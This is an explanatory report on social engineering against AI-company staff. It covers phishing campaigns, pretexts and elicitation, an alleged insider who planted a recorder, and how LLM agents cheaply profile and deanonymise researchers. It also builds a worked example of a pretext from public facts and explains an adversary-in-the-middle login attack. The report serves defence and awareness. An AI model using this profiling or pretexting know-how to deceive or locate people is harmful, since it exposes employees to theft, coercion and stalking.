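# Security Awareness Training Against Social Engineering of AI Staff

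## What is social engineering, and why are AI staff targets?

Social engineering means getting access or information by deceiving or manipulating a person instead of breaking into a system. For example, an engineer might type a password into a fake login page, or a help-desk worker might reset an account for a caller with a convincing story. Security awareness training teaches staff to recognise, refuse and report such attempts. It matters more to companies that build advanced AI than to most employers, because their staff work every day with software and knowledge that foreign governments, criminals and competitors want.

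The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives several definitions of *social engineering*. The narrowest covers only tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password. A broader one also covers unauthorised access and fraud, and describes the method as associating with a person "to gain confidence and trust". This definition suits AI companies better because much of what their staff know is not protected by a login.

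### The main forms of approach

Phishing is the use of fraudulent messages to get someone to click a link, log in or open a file. In one of the definitions in NIST's *phishing* entry, the sender poses as a legitimate business or a reputable person. For example, every researcher at an AI company might get an email that appears to come from the computing team and warns that they will lose access to the training cluster at midnight unless they sign in again. That email is the lure, the message or offer meant to make the target act. Spear phishing is phishing written for one person or a small group, such as an email to one engineer that mentions the training run she spent the week repairing.

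Most social engineering approaches rely on a pretext, a false identity and situation. For example, a man calls IT support and says he joined the evaluation team on Monday, has lost his phone, and has a deadline in an hour. He asks them to register his new phone.

The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* defines elicitation as collecting information that is not readily available, without raising suspicion that anyone is seeking specific facts. It requires no message or login. The SECURE Center's *What are elicitation attempts?* (2025), a handout on research security, lists trade secrets and details of a person's work among the targets, and flattery among the methods. For example, a stranger at a conference dinner might say that nobody has made a certain training method work on large models, and a researcher who has done so might correct him, revealing that the method works.

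A honeypot is a romantic or sexual approach made to gain access, information or leverage. (Security engineers also use the word for a decoy computer.) For example, an engineer might meet someone on a dating app who, after two months together, starts showing a strong interest in when the next model will be finished.

### What staff can give away

The best-known thing an attacker might steal is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid for the research. But the weights are a very large file, too large for an employee to reveal in conversation, and a company can keep them on guarded servers and off laptops. An attacker who deceives an employee is therefore more likely to get a login that brings them a step closer to those servers.

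*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, examines how companies could protect the unpublished techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Some of these techniques fill tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit in a few sentences. Participants in RAND's expert workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

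A stolen method can also keep its value for longer, because the thief can apply it to every later model. But using it takes chips, data and skilled engineers, so a criminal gang would probably have to sell it to someone who has them.

Code contains working versions of many of these methods. Plans (release dates, deals, who is travelling where) help a competitor directly and also supply material for the next pretext. Some employees are valuable to attackers because they can sign or publish software, even if they hold no secrets. Customers' computers use the signature to check that an update comes from the company, so an attacker who takes over the right account can reach everyone who installs the update. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a December 2022 incident in which hackers substituted a malicious package for one component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning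 library, and extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. The hackers attacked the software supply chain rather than a person, but a release engineer who falls for a lure could also let attackers put malicious code on users' machines.

| Role | What a deceived person could give away |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Unpublished methods, results, and which ideas failed |
| Engineers on training and serving systems | Code, and credentials for the servers that hold the weights |
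| Release engineers, maintainers of public software | The power to sign or publish code in the company's name |
| Executives | Strategy, deals, and the authority to order exceptions to the rules |
| Executive assistants | Calendars, travel plans, mailboxes, papers for meetings |
| Recruiters | Candidates' files, team structure, hiring plans that reveal research priorities |
| IT support | Password resets, newly registered sign-in devices, remote control of laptops |

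Training only the staff in the top half of that table would be a mistake. A single phone call can trick IT support into giving an attacker access to someone else's account. Recruiters have to open files from strangers as part of their job, so the usual advice about unexpected attachments is nearly useless to them. An assistant who has never seen any training code may still know which evening the head of research will be in a hotel abroad.

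Social engineering doesn't require a sophisticated attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked twenty experts to rate how feasible each kind of attack was for adversaries at five levels of capability. Social engineering was among the few that the experts considered feasible at every level, down to a lone amateur with several days and $1,000 to spend. The experts were also most concerned about human intelligence work, meaning attacks that go through people. These are the judgements of a small group, not counts of incidents, but the ranking is at least what one would expect if the valuable information is in people's heads.

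### How much one account can open

Five people familiar with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single shared repository (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Anyone with access to the code, even through an ordinary account, could therefore see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own job. In the past, much of the research documentation was on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat program. The repository was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material.

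Employees' internal messages alone can be worth stealing. Fortune (2024), citing the New York Times, reported that an intruder breached OpenAI's internal messaging and obtained details of the company's technology. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but not the public.

According to Reuters' sources, staff began warning senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". According to the summary in Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), three of the sources also told Reuters that researchers' changes to internal testing tools did not always go through regular security review.

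OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights or all of its code. It also said it now reviews the internal tools regularly. One source told Reuters that in August 2026 the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the production engineers onto security infrastructure. On 2 November, the day before the story appeared, the company announced a further security sprint with outside researchers and higher rewards for people who report critical flaws, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

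The sources are anonymous, and some of what they describe is in the past. Radar Digital rightly notes that their accounts do not show that any leak resulted. Nobody has shown that these practices led to the case of the OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors charged in October with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Still, the staff's and the company's accounts are partly compatible, because a company can give staff wide access to code while tightly controlling access to weights. In that case, one deceived engineer could have exposed the methods of many teams without helping the attacker reach the weights.

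Wide access also makes deception easier, because the attacker can target anyone with access to a method instead of only the person who invented it. Suppose a lure goes to *n* people who can all open the same repository, and each independently does what it asks with probability *p*, the failure rate. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 100 people and a failure rate of 2%, that chance is 87%. Training that halves the failure rate lowers it to 63%, while limiting access to ten people, with no training, lowers it to 18%. The inputs are invented, and the true figures should be somewhat lower because real colleagues warn one another. The comparison explains why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation, the practice of giving people only what their own work requires, the central principle of their scheme.

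Compartments have drawbacks. Reuters noted that comparatively open research practices help AI companies recruit and encourage creative work, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether the strictest measures are worth the lost productivity. Internal AI assistants can also undermine compartments. An assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal restricted material to an employee who isn't allowed to open it, so anyone who takes over that employee's account could get whatever the assistant can read.

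### The stages of an approach

A social engineering attack on an employee usually has five stages: choosing a target, making contact, building trust, making the request and exploiting the result. Real attacks sometimes skip stages or return to earlier ones. A mass phishing email relies on a familiar logo for trust, whereas someone running a honeypot may spend a year building it. Separating the stages is useful mainly because a different countermeasure works best at each one.

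To choose a target, an attacker has to find out who works on what. A company can make that harder by reviewing what staff publish and post, and by giving sensitive projects codenames. These measures help relatively little at a research company, where people give talks and publish papers under their own names. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reserve publication reviews and social media policies for the fourth of their five security levels, which is designed to defend against the standard operations of leading state agencies.

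Technical filters mostly work at the contact stage. Mail filtering stops many crude lures, and a protective domain name service blocks a laptop from connecting to known attack sites. Neither helps when the message arrives on a private phone or the attacker approaches someone in a bar. In those cases, it helps to check the person's identity by another route, such as calling the colleague on a number from the company directory. People who share an office can lean over and ask whether a colleague sent an email, but remote work has made this informal check less common.

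Training matters most while the attacker is building trust, because software detects almost nothing at this stage and only the employee can notice that a new acquaintance keeps steering the conversation back to work. Defense at this stage also depends on suspicious-contact reports, in which employees tell the security team about approaches that may be attempts to gain access or information. One odd conversation means little, but if four colleagues report the same friendly consultant, the security team has reason to act.

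The best defence depends on what the attacker requests. If the attacker wants a login, the strongest measure is phishing-resistant authentication, in which employees sign in with a cryptographic key that works only on the genuine site, so they have no password or code to hand over. RAND's researchers warn that slightly more advanced social engineering can overcome the most common forms of multifactor sign-in. If the attacker wants an action, such as an account reset or a software release, the company can require a second person to approve it. Neither measure helps when the attacker simply asks a question over dinner. The information is then protected only if the employee recognises the attempt and declines to answer, or does not know the answer.

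The last stage begins after someone has been fooled, but defenders can still limit the damage. Restricting what each employee can access limits what the attacker finds, and administrator rights that expire after a few hours limit what the attacker can change. Monitoring laptops and unusual downloads may reveal the intrusion. A quick report from the employee also lets the security team cut off the stolen account before the attacker has read everything it can open.

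Training therefore has a useful but limited role. It first appears at the second level of the RAND scheme, as one of that level's 18 measures. Its stated aim is only to make researchers generally aware that adversaries might be trying to steal their work.

### Deceived and recruited employees

The employees described so far do not know they are helping an attacker, but a recruited employee does. Recruits may act for money, out of ideology or resentment, or under threat, and a capable state may even prepare its own candidate and help that person get a sensitive job. Deceived employees are on the company's side and will usually follow good advice once they have it. Awareness training does little to stop recruited employees, who may even learn from it what the security team looks for. Against them, a company relies on screening, monitoring and, above all, limited access, which works just as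 well when an employee has been deceived.

Deception can turn into coercion, and some attackers plan for this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an adversary who persuades an employee to do something improper that seems minor, such as sharing an internal document with a supposed consultant. The adversary later tells the employee that this was a serious and possibly criminal breach, and threatens to expose him unless he keeps helping. Each further favour gives the adversary more to threaten him with. An employee who reports the first document the same day leaves the blackmailer with very little leverage, provided that the company does not punish people for coming forward.

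## Which attacks on AI company staff are on record?

Only a handful of attacks on AI company staff are publicly documented in any detail. In 2024, hackers sent phishing emails to people tied to one American AI company. In 2026, another group used the names of AI insiders, but it targeted policy experts outside the companies. The third well-documented case, the prosecution of an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recorder, may not have involved deceiving an employee.

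### The SugarGh0st emails of May 2024

In May 2024 the email security company Proofpoint found a phishing campaign that appeared to target fewer than ten people, all directly connected to a single leading AI organisation in the United States, which Proofpoint did not name. The emails came from a free webmail account, mentioned an AI tool and asked the recipient to open an attached archive. Anyone who opened the file inside would have seen an ordinary document while SugarGh0st installed itself in the background. SugarGh0st is a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control a computer remotely, record what its user types and copy files.

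OpenAI published its own account, *SweetSpecter* (2024), that October and named it after the group it blamed for the attack. According to OpenAI, an attacker posing as a ChatGPT user had emailed some of its employees in May to ask for support. The attachment displayed a list of supposed ChatGPT error messages and installed the SugarGh0st malware.

The two accounts almost certainly describe the same emails, and therefore a single incident, although neither company says so outright. The month, the malware and the small number of recipients match. Proofpoint tracks the senders as UNK_SweetSpecter, and OpenAI's account includes a redacted copy of the email, credited to Proofpoint.

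The pretext suited a company with a mass-market product, because its staff expect complaints from strangers and customers often have reason to attach evidence of a problem. Proofpoint also noted that the sender wanted to be connected with "technical personnel". If a recipient had forwarded the email to an engineer, the engineer would have received the malware from a trusted colleague.

Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, based on the lure, the choice of recipients and the sender's interest in a specific piece of software. It also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 on American plans to limit China's access to generative AI. The timing is weak evidence of a motive. Proofpoint first observed the malware files and their control server on the day of the report, so the attackers had probably prepared the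 emails before it appeared.

The evidence that the attackers were Chinese is also modest. Cisco Talos, the security research group that first described SugarGh0st in November 2023, found Simplified Chinese names in the editing history of two decoy documents. SugarGh0st is a modified version of Gh0st RAT, which Chinese hackers have used since at least 2008. Proofpoint found similar language traces in the group's earlier campaigns but had no further intelligence to support the attribution. Names in a file's history are easy to fake, and Gh0st RAT is widely available. OpenAI wrote of a "suspected China-based adversary", citing a source it called credible but did not name. If that source was Proofpoint, as the shared copy of the email suggests, the two companies' attributions are not independent.

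OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it believed the attackers had targeted and found that existing mail filters had kept the emails out of their corporate inboxes, so the employees did not have to use their training there. The attackers had also written to personal accounts, which a company's filters do not cover. OpenAI said the attempts failed but did not report a separate outcome for those accounts.

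While tracing the attackers' infrastructure, OpenAI found that the group was also using ChatGPT. The group had asked it which themes would interest government employees and requested variations on a job recruitment message, so it was apparently working on other pretexts too. OpenAI banned the accounts and judged that everything its models had given the group was available from public sources.

### TA419 and the borrowed names of 2026

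Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) was the first public report on TA419, a group the company considers aligned with China. Mascellino (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*, dates the group's phishing to at least April 2025. The group had been trying to steal passwords from think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan.

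In February 2026 the group posed as a senior employee of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wrote to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026), citing CNN, reports that the subject line asked for feedback on the military use of Claude. From 8 July the group used the name of Lynne Parker, a former deputy head of the White House's science and technology office, and later that of Heidi Crebo-Rediker, a former State Department economist.

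The first emails contained nothing harmful. They invited the recipient to sit on a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to help with a Senate committee's report on AI export controls. Only people who replied received a link to a fake Microsoft login page.

That page carried out an adversary-in-the-middle attack. It relayed whatever the victim typed to Microsoft's real login service, so the password and the one-time code both worked. The attackers then kept the session token, which keeps a user logged in, so they could use the account without logging in themselves.

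This attack is harder to train against than ordinary phishing because advice to inspect links and attachments doesn't help with a first email that has neither. By the time the link arrives, the victim has already replied and thinks they are dealing with a known expert.

Reuters identified one of the targets as Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs a technology policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania (*Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, Reuters story carried by ChinaTechNews, 2026). The false Parker invited him to join a new AI policy project. He told Reuters that the invitation "felt slightly, nebulously off", and he realised that the sender was an impostor after checking with others in the field. The real Parker knew of one other person who had received suspicious messages in her name. Proofpoint declined to name any targets,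 and neither Reuters nor Mascellino reports whether anyone lost an account.

The emails went to fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, including experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Proofpoint saw this as a sign of "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". That reasoning is sensible, because someone who studies export controls has no access to model weights or training code but may know which restrictions officials are considering, and those restrictions affect what China can buy. TA419 had previously concentrated on defence, national security, energy and foreign policy, and Proofpoint sees its interest in AI as an extension of that work.

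The word "alone" matters, however. In Stan's paraphrase, the group is concerned with policy rather than with stealing technology, which is a firmer conclusion than Proofpoint drew. A policy expert's mailbox may well contain correspondence with people at AI companies, which would give the next impostor real names, current projects and a writing style to copy.

Proofpoint attributed the campaign to China based on the malware, the infrastructure and the targets, which fit the priorities of Chinese intelligence. Because it used the targets to infer both who the attackers were and what they wanted, a mistake about one would probably carry over to the other. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

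These emails belong in this record mainly because of the February pretext, in which the attackers impersonated an Anthropic employee to deceive someone at another organisation. Anthropic's mail filters could not have stopped this, but an AI company can at least make it easy for outsiders to check whether a message came from its staff. Proofpoint expects the group to keep impersonating real experts, and advises people in the field to treat unsolicited contact about their subject as a possible pretext and verify it through a separate channel.

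### The recorder at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications. The case has not yet gone to trial.

OpenAI staff found the recorder on about 30 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). It was hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. Its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates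 before the discovery, although he had no authority to use the room or join those meetings.

ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes a memo that prosecutors filed to keep Alfozan in custody. Prosecutors alleged that he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. The royal told him about a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and repeatedly tried to recruit him for it. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. Asked when he would leave OpenAI, he allegedly said he would wait until his stock vested. He had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, at the start of his parental leave.

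Prosecutors also alleged that he used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to search for internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. He allegedly also used it to look for the OpenAI officials most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. With the tool, he would not have had to ask colleagues, who might have wondered why he wanted to know.

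Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government or stealing trade secrets, though they have said he could face additional serious charges. To show espionage, they would need evidence that he made the recordings for someone else or passed them on. A foreign job offer is legal, and AI engineers get many offers. Someone considering a move to Riyadh might also look up his employer's Saudi contacts for his own reasons.

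The defence has focused on this gap. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, quotes a motion by Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, which said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that Rizk had no support for assuming their investigation was complete. They say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings from OpenAI made throughout September, many with discussions of "what may be trade secrets". Both sides could be right, since recordings can contain trade secrets without proving what the person who made them intended.

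The dates suggest the discovery may have come late. If someone installed the recorder on about 28 September, it cannot have captured the meetings from earlier in the month, so either another device recorded them or someone had also placed this one earlier. The Justice Department calls the recorder "Recording Device 1", which is consistent with there being a second.

Judge Alex Tse initially kept Alfozan in custody as a flight risk. At a hearing on 19 October, he objected to a letter in which the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay bail of any amount, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. On 24 November he allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release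 of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Alfozan is to pay half of the bond and three long-term friends guarantee the rest. Jury selection begins on 20 January 2027.

Even if every allegation is true, nobody tricked Alfozan into planting a recorder. The case is still relevant because the alleged recruitment took the form of a friendly, persistent job offer over many months, which an employee might not think to report. OpenAI says it identified Alfozan, referred the matter to the FBI and dismissed him. It has found no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

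### Why the record is so thin

Lawsuits add little to these cases. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI over confidential information that former xAI employees had allegedly brought to OpenAI. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case without leave to amend because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Such disputes concern what people take to a new employer and usually reveal nothing about outsiders deceiving staff. Attackers can also harm an AI company without approaching its employees, as when the compromise of Axios, a widely used programming library, affected OpenAI.

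Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about successful attacks, because disclosure can alarm customers and investors and show other attackers what works. OpenAI, for example, did not announce the 2023 intrusion into its internal messaging. Such a heavily targeted company has probably faced more than one blocked phishing campaign and one hidden recorder.

Failed attacks are also easier to publish than successful ones. A blocked email leaves a copy for analysts to study and makes the defender look competent, while a victim who never notices the theft has nothing to report. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers make 100 attempts and 10 succeed, and that companies notice half of the failures but only one in ten of the successes. They would then know of 45 failures and one success, so the attacks would appear to work about 2% of the time instead of 10%. Known cases would understate the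 success rate in this way whenever successful attacks are harder to notice than failed ones.

The record is also skewed heavily towards email, because security vendors can see email. Proofpoint can examine a suspicious attachment but cannot observe a conversation at a conference dinner or a relationship that began on a dating app. The absence of such cases from its reports is therefore almost no evidence of how often they happen.

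Vendors also have a commercial interest in publicity. Proofpoint sells email filtering and awareness training, and a report about Chinese spies pursuing AI experts advertises both. That is a reason to be careful with its attributions, though the company showed some restraint in 2024, when it wrote that the SugarGh0st attackers used no technically sophisticated malware and that it could not tie them with high confidence to a specific state objective. Officials have their own reasons to emphasise a foreign threat. When the Justice Department announced Alfozan's arrest, the director of national intelligence spoke of winning a global superintelligence race, but six weeks later the judge said that the government had no spy story.

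None of these cases involved a known theft of model weights through social engineering. The attackers in 2024 may have hoped to steal weights, but OpenAI says their attempts failed. TA419 wrote to people who had no weights to give away. This is limited reassurance for an AI company, because a thief who copied a model would want to keep the theft secret and the victim might not know.

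## What can an attacker learn about AI researchers from public sources?

An attacker can usually learn from public sources what an AI researcher works on, who she works with, where she will speak next month and often where she lives. The group that emailed OpenAI staff in 2024 had some of their private email addresses and could have found them this way. Software can now assemble such a profile for a few dollars. Removing the information is harder, because most of it is on websites that the researcher does not control.

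### Where the information is

| Source | What it reveals | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and their acknowledgements | Research topic, collaborators, who helped with what | Almost nobody, once published |
| Credits in system cards (a company's safety reports on its models) | Who works on which model, sometimes on which part | The employer, before publication |
| LinkedIn | Role, career history, colleagues | The employee |
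| GitHub commits (saved changes to public code) | Email address, tools, working hours | The employee, but copies survive |
| Conference programmes | Where someone will be, and when | The organiser |
| Social media | Family, hobbies, travel, complaints about work | The employee and her friends |
| Data brokers | Home address, birth date, phone number | The broker, on request |
| Breached data | Old passwords, private accounts | Nobody |
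| Press reports | Star hires, pay, quarrels | The publisher, rarely |

Contributor credits vary a lot in how much they reveal. A long alphabetical list shows only that someone worked on a model. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 grouped contributors by task, so an attacker interested in distributed training infrastructure could narrow a long list to a handful of people. News stories can be just as specific. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, names OpenAI's head of corporate security and gives his length of service at the FBI and the month he joined. An attacker could use his name to impersonate the security department.

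Data brokers collect and sell personal information about people who never gave it to them. *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), from California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, lists home addresses, dates of birth and precise location among the data they may hold. Brokers that register in California must disclose whether they shared or sold data in the past year to a "foreign actor", which the law defines as China, Iran, North Korea or Russia.

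Some exposure comes from default settings that people never change. Instagram, X and TikTok accounts are public by default, while Facebook starts with friends only (Casoria and Romano, 2026, *Social-HUMINT*). Files can also carry hidden details. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 49 images their profiling program had collected and found that seven still held data about how they were made, sometimes including the location.

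### Five harmless facts

Suppose that Ruth Aldous, an invented researcher, works on training methods at an AI company. An attacker finds five facts about her:

1. Her latest paper has a university co-author, Piet Maas.
2. The acknowledgements thank Maas's laboratory for preparing the test data.
3. She is speaking at a conference in Vienna on Thursday at two o'clock.
4. Maas moved to a new university last month, according to his LinkedIn page.
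5. An old GitHub commit contains her private email address.

On Thursday morning a message from "Maas" reaches that private address. The sender claims to have found an error in the test data that changes one of her graphs, and links to a supposedly corrected file. The attacker is posing as her co-author, and took the subject from the acknowledgements and the deadline from the programme. Maas's move explains the unfamiliar sender address, and writing to her private address avoids her employer's mail filter.

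The private email address is the easiest of the five facts to remove. GitHub lets users attach a no-reply address to future commits, which takes a few minutes. Her old commits will still contain the real one, and other people may have copied them, so she should also tell her collaborators that she never handles work in that mailbox. Any work message that arrives there is then suspicious, however well written. A publisher, a conference organiser and Maas control the other four facts.

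### How well software builds profiles

In 2024, researchers mostly tested whether a language model could extract personal details from a page that someone had already found. *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures* (2024) compared ten models on synthetic profiles and on real web pages about celebrities, doctors and computer science professors, and larger models did better. Newer systems also search for the information themselves. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 system by Kim and colleagues that collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%.

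Chen and colleagues ran the test whose subjects most resemble an AI company's staff. They chose 30 first authors at random from a recent computer science conference, asked for their consent, and gave the program only each person's name and main affiliation. The program searched the web, discarded results about other people, read the remaining pages and photographs, and used each new fact to plan its next search. Reviewers then checked every fact by hand.

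The program found about 96 facts per person when it used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 93% of them were correct. Each profile took about 21 minutes and cost less than $3, so profiling 1,000 employees would cost less than $3,000. The program found 70 facts per person in about five minutes when it used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with nearly the same accuracy. Human experts took 18 minutes per person and found 15 facts, all of them correct.

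The comparison with the experts may make the software look better than it is, since a program that records every publication and account separately will produce a high count, while an investigator notes what seems useful. The reviewers also checked only what the program had found, so nobody knows how much it missed.

Even a low error rate matters to an attacker, because one wrong detail can ruin a pretext. If each fact has a 93% chance of being right and errors are independent, a story that needs five facts has about a 70% chance of getting them all right (0.93^5). With GPT-4.1, which got only 79% of its facts right, the chance is 31%. However, an attacker can check the important facts first, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones in this test.

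Researchers are easier to profile than most people because universities and publishers keep orderly public records of them. In a second trial, Chen and colleagues used a program running on GPT-4.1 to profile 30 volunteers with varied occupations. It found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them.

The program inferred some of those facts by combining information from several pages. One volunteer had posted from cafés near work during the week, from another city at weekends, and from expensive restaurants in both places. From these posts, the program worked out the volunteer's weekly journey, family home location and approximate wealth, all of which the volunteer confirmed.

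Profiles like these would also help a fake recruiter. Chen and colleagues showed the volunteers job suggestions without revealing which ones were based on their profiles. When the other suggestions used no prior knowledge of the person, 90% of the suggestions volunteers picked were based on the profiles. Casoria and Romano's program predicted better than chance which of several personalised approaches a participant would prefer. Neither result measures how many people would fall for a real lure.

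#### Anonymous accounts

A researcher who is careful under her own name may talk freely under a pseudonym. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how much protection a pseudonym gives. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, handles and links, and asked an AI agent to find the person on the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

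These users had not tried to hide, and Lermen and colleagues accept that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. Their other test was more realistic, using partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published with scientists about their use of AI. The agent appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. A description of an unusual project can be enough to identify its author, so an AI researcher who complains anonymously about a failed training run could be identified, since such projects are very unusual.

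Most of this evidence comes from pages that anyone can open. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review, notes that one broad group of studies on automated collection used only English-language sources on the ordinary web. None tested encrypted platforms or material falsified to mislead the collector. A state could combine automated collection with breached databases and learn more than the published results show.

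### The Palantir stalking case

Profiles can also help someone find where an employee lives. On 18 November 2026, American prosecutors announced the indictment of Igor D'iu, a Russian national, on charges of acting as an agent of a foreign government, conspiring to do so, interstate stalking and identity-document fraud. The Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) does not name the company whose employees he allegedly followed, but Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, reports that it is understood to be Palantir, whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia.

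According to the court papers Martin describes, D'iu's handlers sent him "target packages" on employees, including one executive. The packages listed relatives, career histories, home addresses, and strengths and weaknesses. D'iu allegedly posed as a food delivery driver and knocked on doors to check who lived there. Investigators say all four addresses in the handlers' messages belonged to employees. They also found Google searches for employees' home addresses in accounts under D'iu's own name.

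He allegedly photographed employees' laptop screens at two cafés near the Palo Alto office. Prosecutors say he also carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could operate remotely to collect data from employees nearby. It is unclear from the filings whether the handlers obtained any data.

The investigation began after a car chase, which Inquisitr's *Federal grand jury indicts Igor D'iu on Russia agent and stalking charges* (2026) dates to about 3 September. D'iu allegedly followed a female employee for nearly 30 miles from the office towards San Francisco and ran a red light as she tried to get away. She called the emergency number and sought help from a patrol car. Police said he told them he had wanted to ask her on a date. Federal agents arrested him on 30 October, and he has been in custody since his first court appearance on 2 November. No court has ruled on the charges.

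Martin does not say where the handlers got their profiles. They would not have needed a source inside the company, since careers are on LinkedIn and data brokers sell home addresses. The visits to employees' homes suggest that the handlers did not fully trust their addresses. Missing or outdated broker records would therefore have made their work riskier, because each check meant sending a man to a door where someone might remember him. But the chase started at the office, which anyone can find on a map, so removing personal data would not have prevented it.

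D'iu told investigators that his handlers said they were targeting the company for helping Ukraine. An AI company that sells to armed forces could be targeted for a similar reason, and so could its employees, even those who hold no secrets.

### Does removal work?

Asking data brokers to delete their records is the best-tested remedy, but the results are mediocre. *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 71 people subscribed to one of four paid removal services. After 30 days, the services had removed 48.2% of the records they had found. Participants recognised only 41.1% of the records as being about them, so much of the effort went into deleting information about strangers with similar names. Most participants were students, who may have fewer records than a senior researcher who owns a home.

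An earlier study, Consumer Reports' *Data Defense*, tested seven services that remove personal data from people-search sites. Schneier on Security's *People-Search Site Removal Services Largely Ineffective* (2024) reports that every participant still appeared on some of the 13 sites after four months. In He and colleagues' summary of the study, the services removed 35% of the records and manual opt-outs removed 70%, but only four people opted out manually. The Record reported that deleted data often came back weeks or months later, and that some removal services had financial partnerships with the sites they were supposed to remove data from.

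California, where many AI staff work, now offers a free alternative. Residents can send one deletion request to more than 600 brokers in under ten minutes, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days and act on them within 90 days. According to JD Supra's *California's Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*, they must also keep lists of people whose data they may not collect or sell again, which should help with records that reappear. But brokers may keep information that the government makes public, which can include who owns a house.

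On 24 November the agency said that more than 600,000 people had used the platform, with an average of over 200 deletions each. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, points out that brokers report the status of these requests themselves. This is a weakness, since the agency has caught brokers giving incorrect information when they register.

All these figures count records, and neither He and colleagues nor Consumer Reports measured whether people received fewer phishing messages or unwanted visitors afterwards. Removal is still worth ten minutes for a Californian, mainly because it makes a home address harder to find, but it doesn't affect papers, programmes or LinkedIn.

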